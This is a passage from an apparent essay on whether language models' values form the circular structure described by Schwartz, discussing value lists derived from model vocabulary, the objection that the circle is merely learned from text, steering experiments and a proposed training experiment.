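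All these studies start from human values or moral statements, so they can miss goals that matter to a model but are not on Schwartz's list. Ye and colleagues (2025) instead built value systems from models' own vocabulary. According to Zheng and colleagues, Biedma and colleagues (2024) also try to derive a value system from descriptions that models generate.

A model's values might form a circle without including anything like tradition or hedonism. The other studies test for the circle and for human-like values together, but this approach could separate them. Researchers could collect the words models use to justify their choices, such as accuracy, caution or brevity, and combine words with the same meaning. They would then have many models rate how important each one is and check whether two dimensions account for the correlations between ratings. If they do, and the order of the values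 stays the same with new models and new wording, the values form a circle whatever they are about.

A list made this way is harder to compare with human results, which is why Zheng and colleagues gave people and models the same statements. The list would still reflect human influence, because models learned their vocabulary from us. A model that explains a choice with the word "caution" may also have made it for another reason, so the researchers would still have to check that the ratings predict what the models do.

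### A circle learned from text

The main objection to taking any of these circles as evidence about agents in general is that a model can learn them without having conflicting goals. A model can learn from travel writing that Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille without travelling. In the same way, it can learn that people who love adventure tend to care less about tradition. When people compare the meanings of value words, their judgments of similarity alone reproduce much of the circle, so text contains plenty of the information a model needs to learn it.

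Rozen and colleagues point out a difficulty for this objection. Someone who holds competing values may feel torn and gradually settle on a more coherent set, but a text can present both sides of a dilemma without resolving it. Earlier studies that counted value words in newspapers and social media didn't always find the relations Schwartz predicts. Rozen and colleagues suggest that language models may do better because they take context into account. They also think models may have learned coherent profiles during later training, when developers shape how a model responds. Comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training would show when the circle appears. But if it appeared only in the later stages, it could still be copied from the people whose feedback was used in training.

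Defenders of the circle can reply that the origin of a structure doesn't settle what it does. Someone who learned to fear snakes from stories still jumps when he sees one. The steering experiments support this reply, because the directions changed what models did as well as how they described values. Jin and colleagues could steer a model towards a value even after a prompt had told it to play someone who violates that value.

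The reply is convincing if we want to predict how a model will behave. A developer who makes a model more ambitious should check whether it has also become less considerate, regardless of where it learned to connect the two. But the reply doesn't support the claim that any agent with several goals and limited means would develop the circle. Models that learned the pattern from people repeat the human case, so testing a hundred of them wouldn't provide a hundred independent cases.

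An experiment could show whether consequences can change a structure learned from text. Researchers would train two copies of a model on different versions of a text-based game with the same characters and vocabulary. Helping other characters would earn points in one version and lose points in the other. The researchers would then compare the two copies' directions for achievement and benevolence and see how each copy behaves in a new game. If the values have moved closer together in the copy that gained from helping and further apart in the other, the consequences have changed what the model learned from text. If both copies still treat the values as opposites to the same degree, the game's consequences were not enough to change the learned pattern.

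A pattern that doesn't adapt could also give an agent conflicts it has no practical reason to have. People often have to choose between working late and visiting a friend, and their writing reflects this. A program that runs as a thousand copies rarely faces that choice, but if it has learned from us that ambitious people neglect their friends, it may become less helpful whenever it pursues success. Running more copies won't change that, because the conflict doesn't come from a shortage of time.
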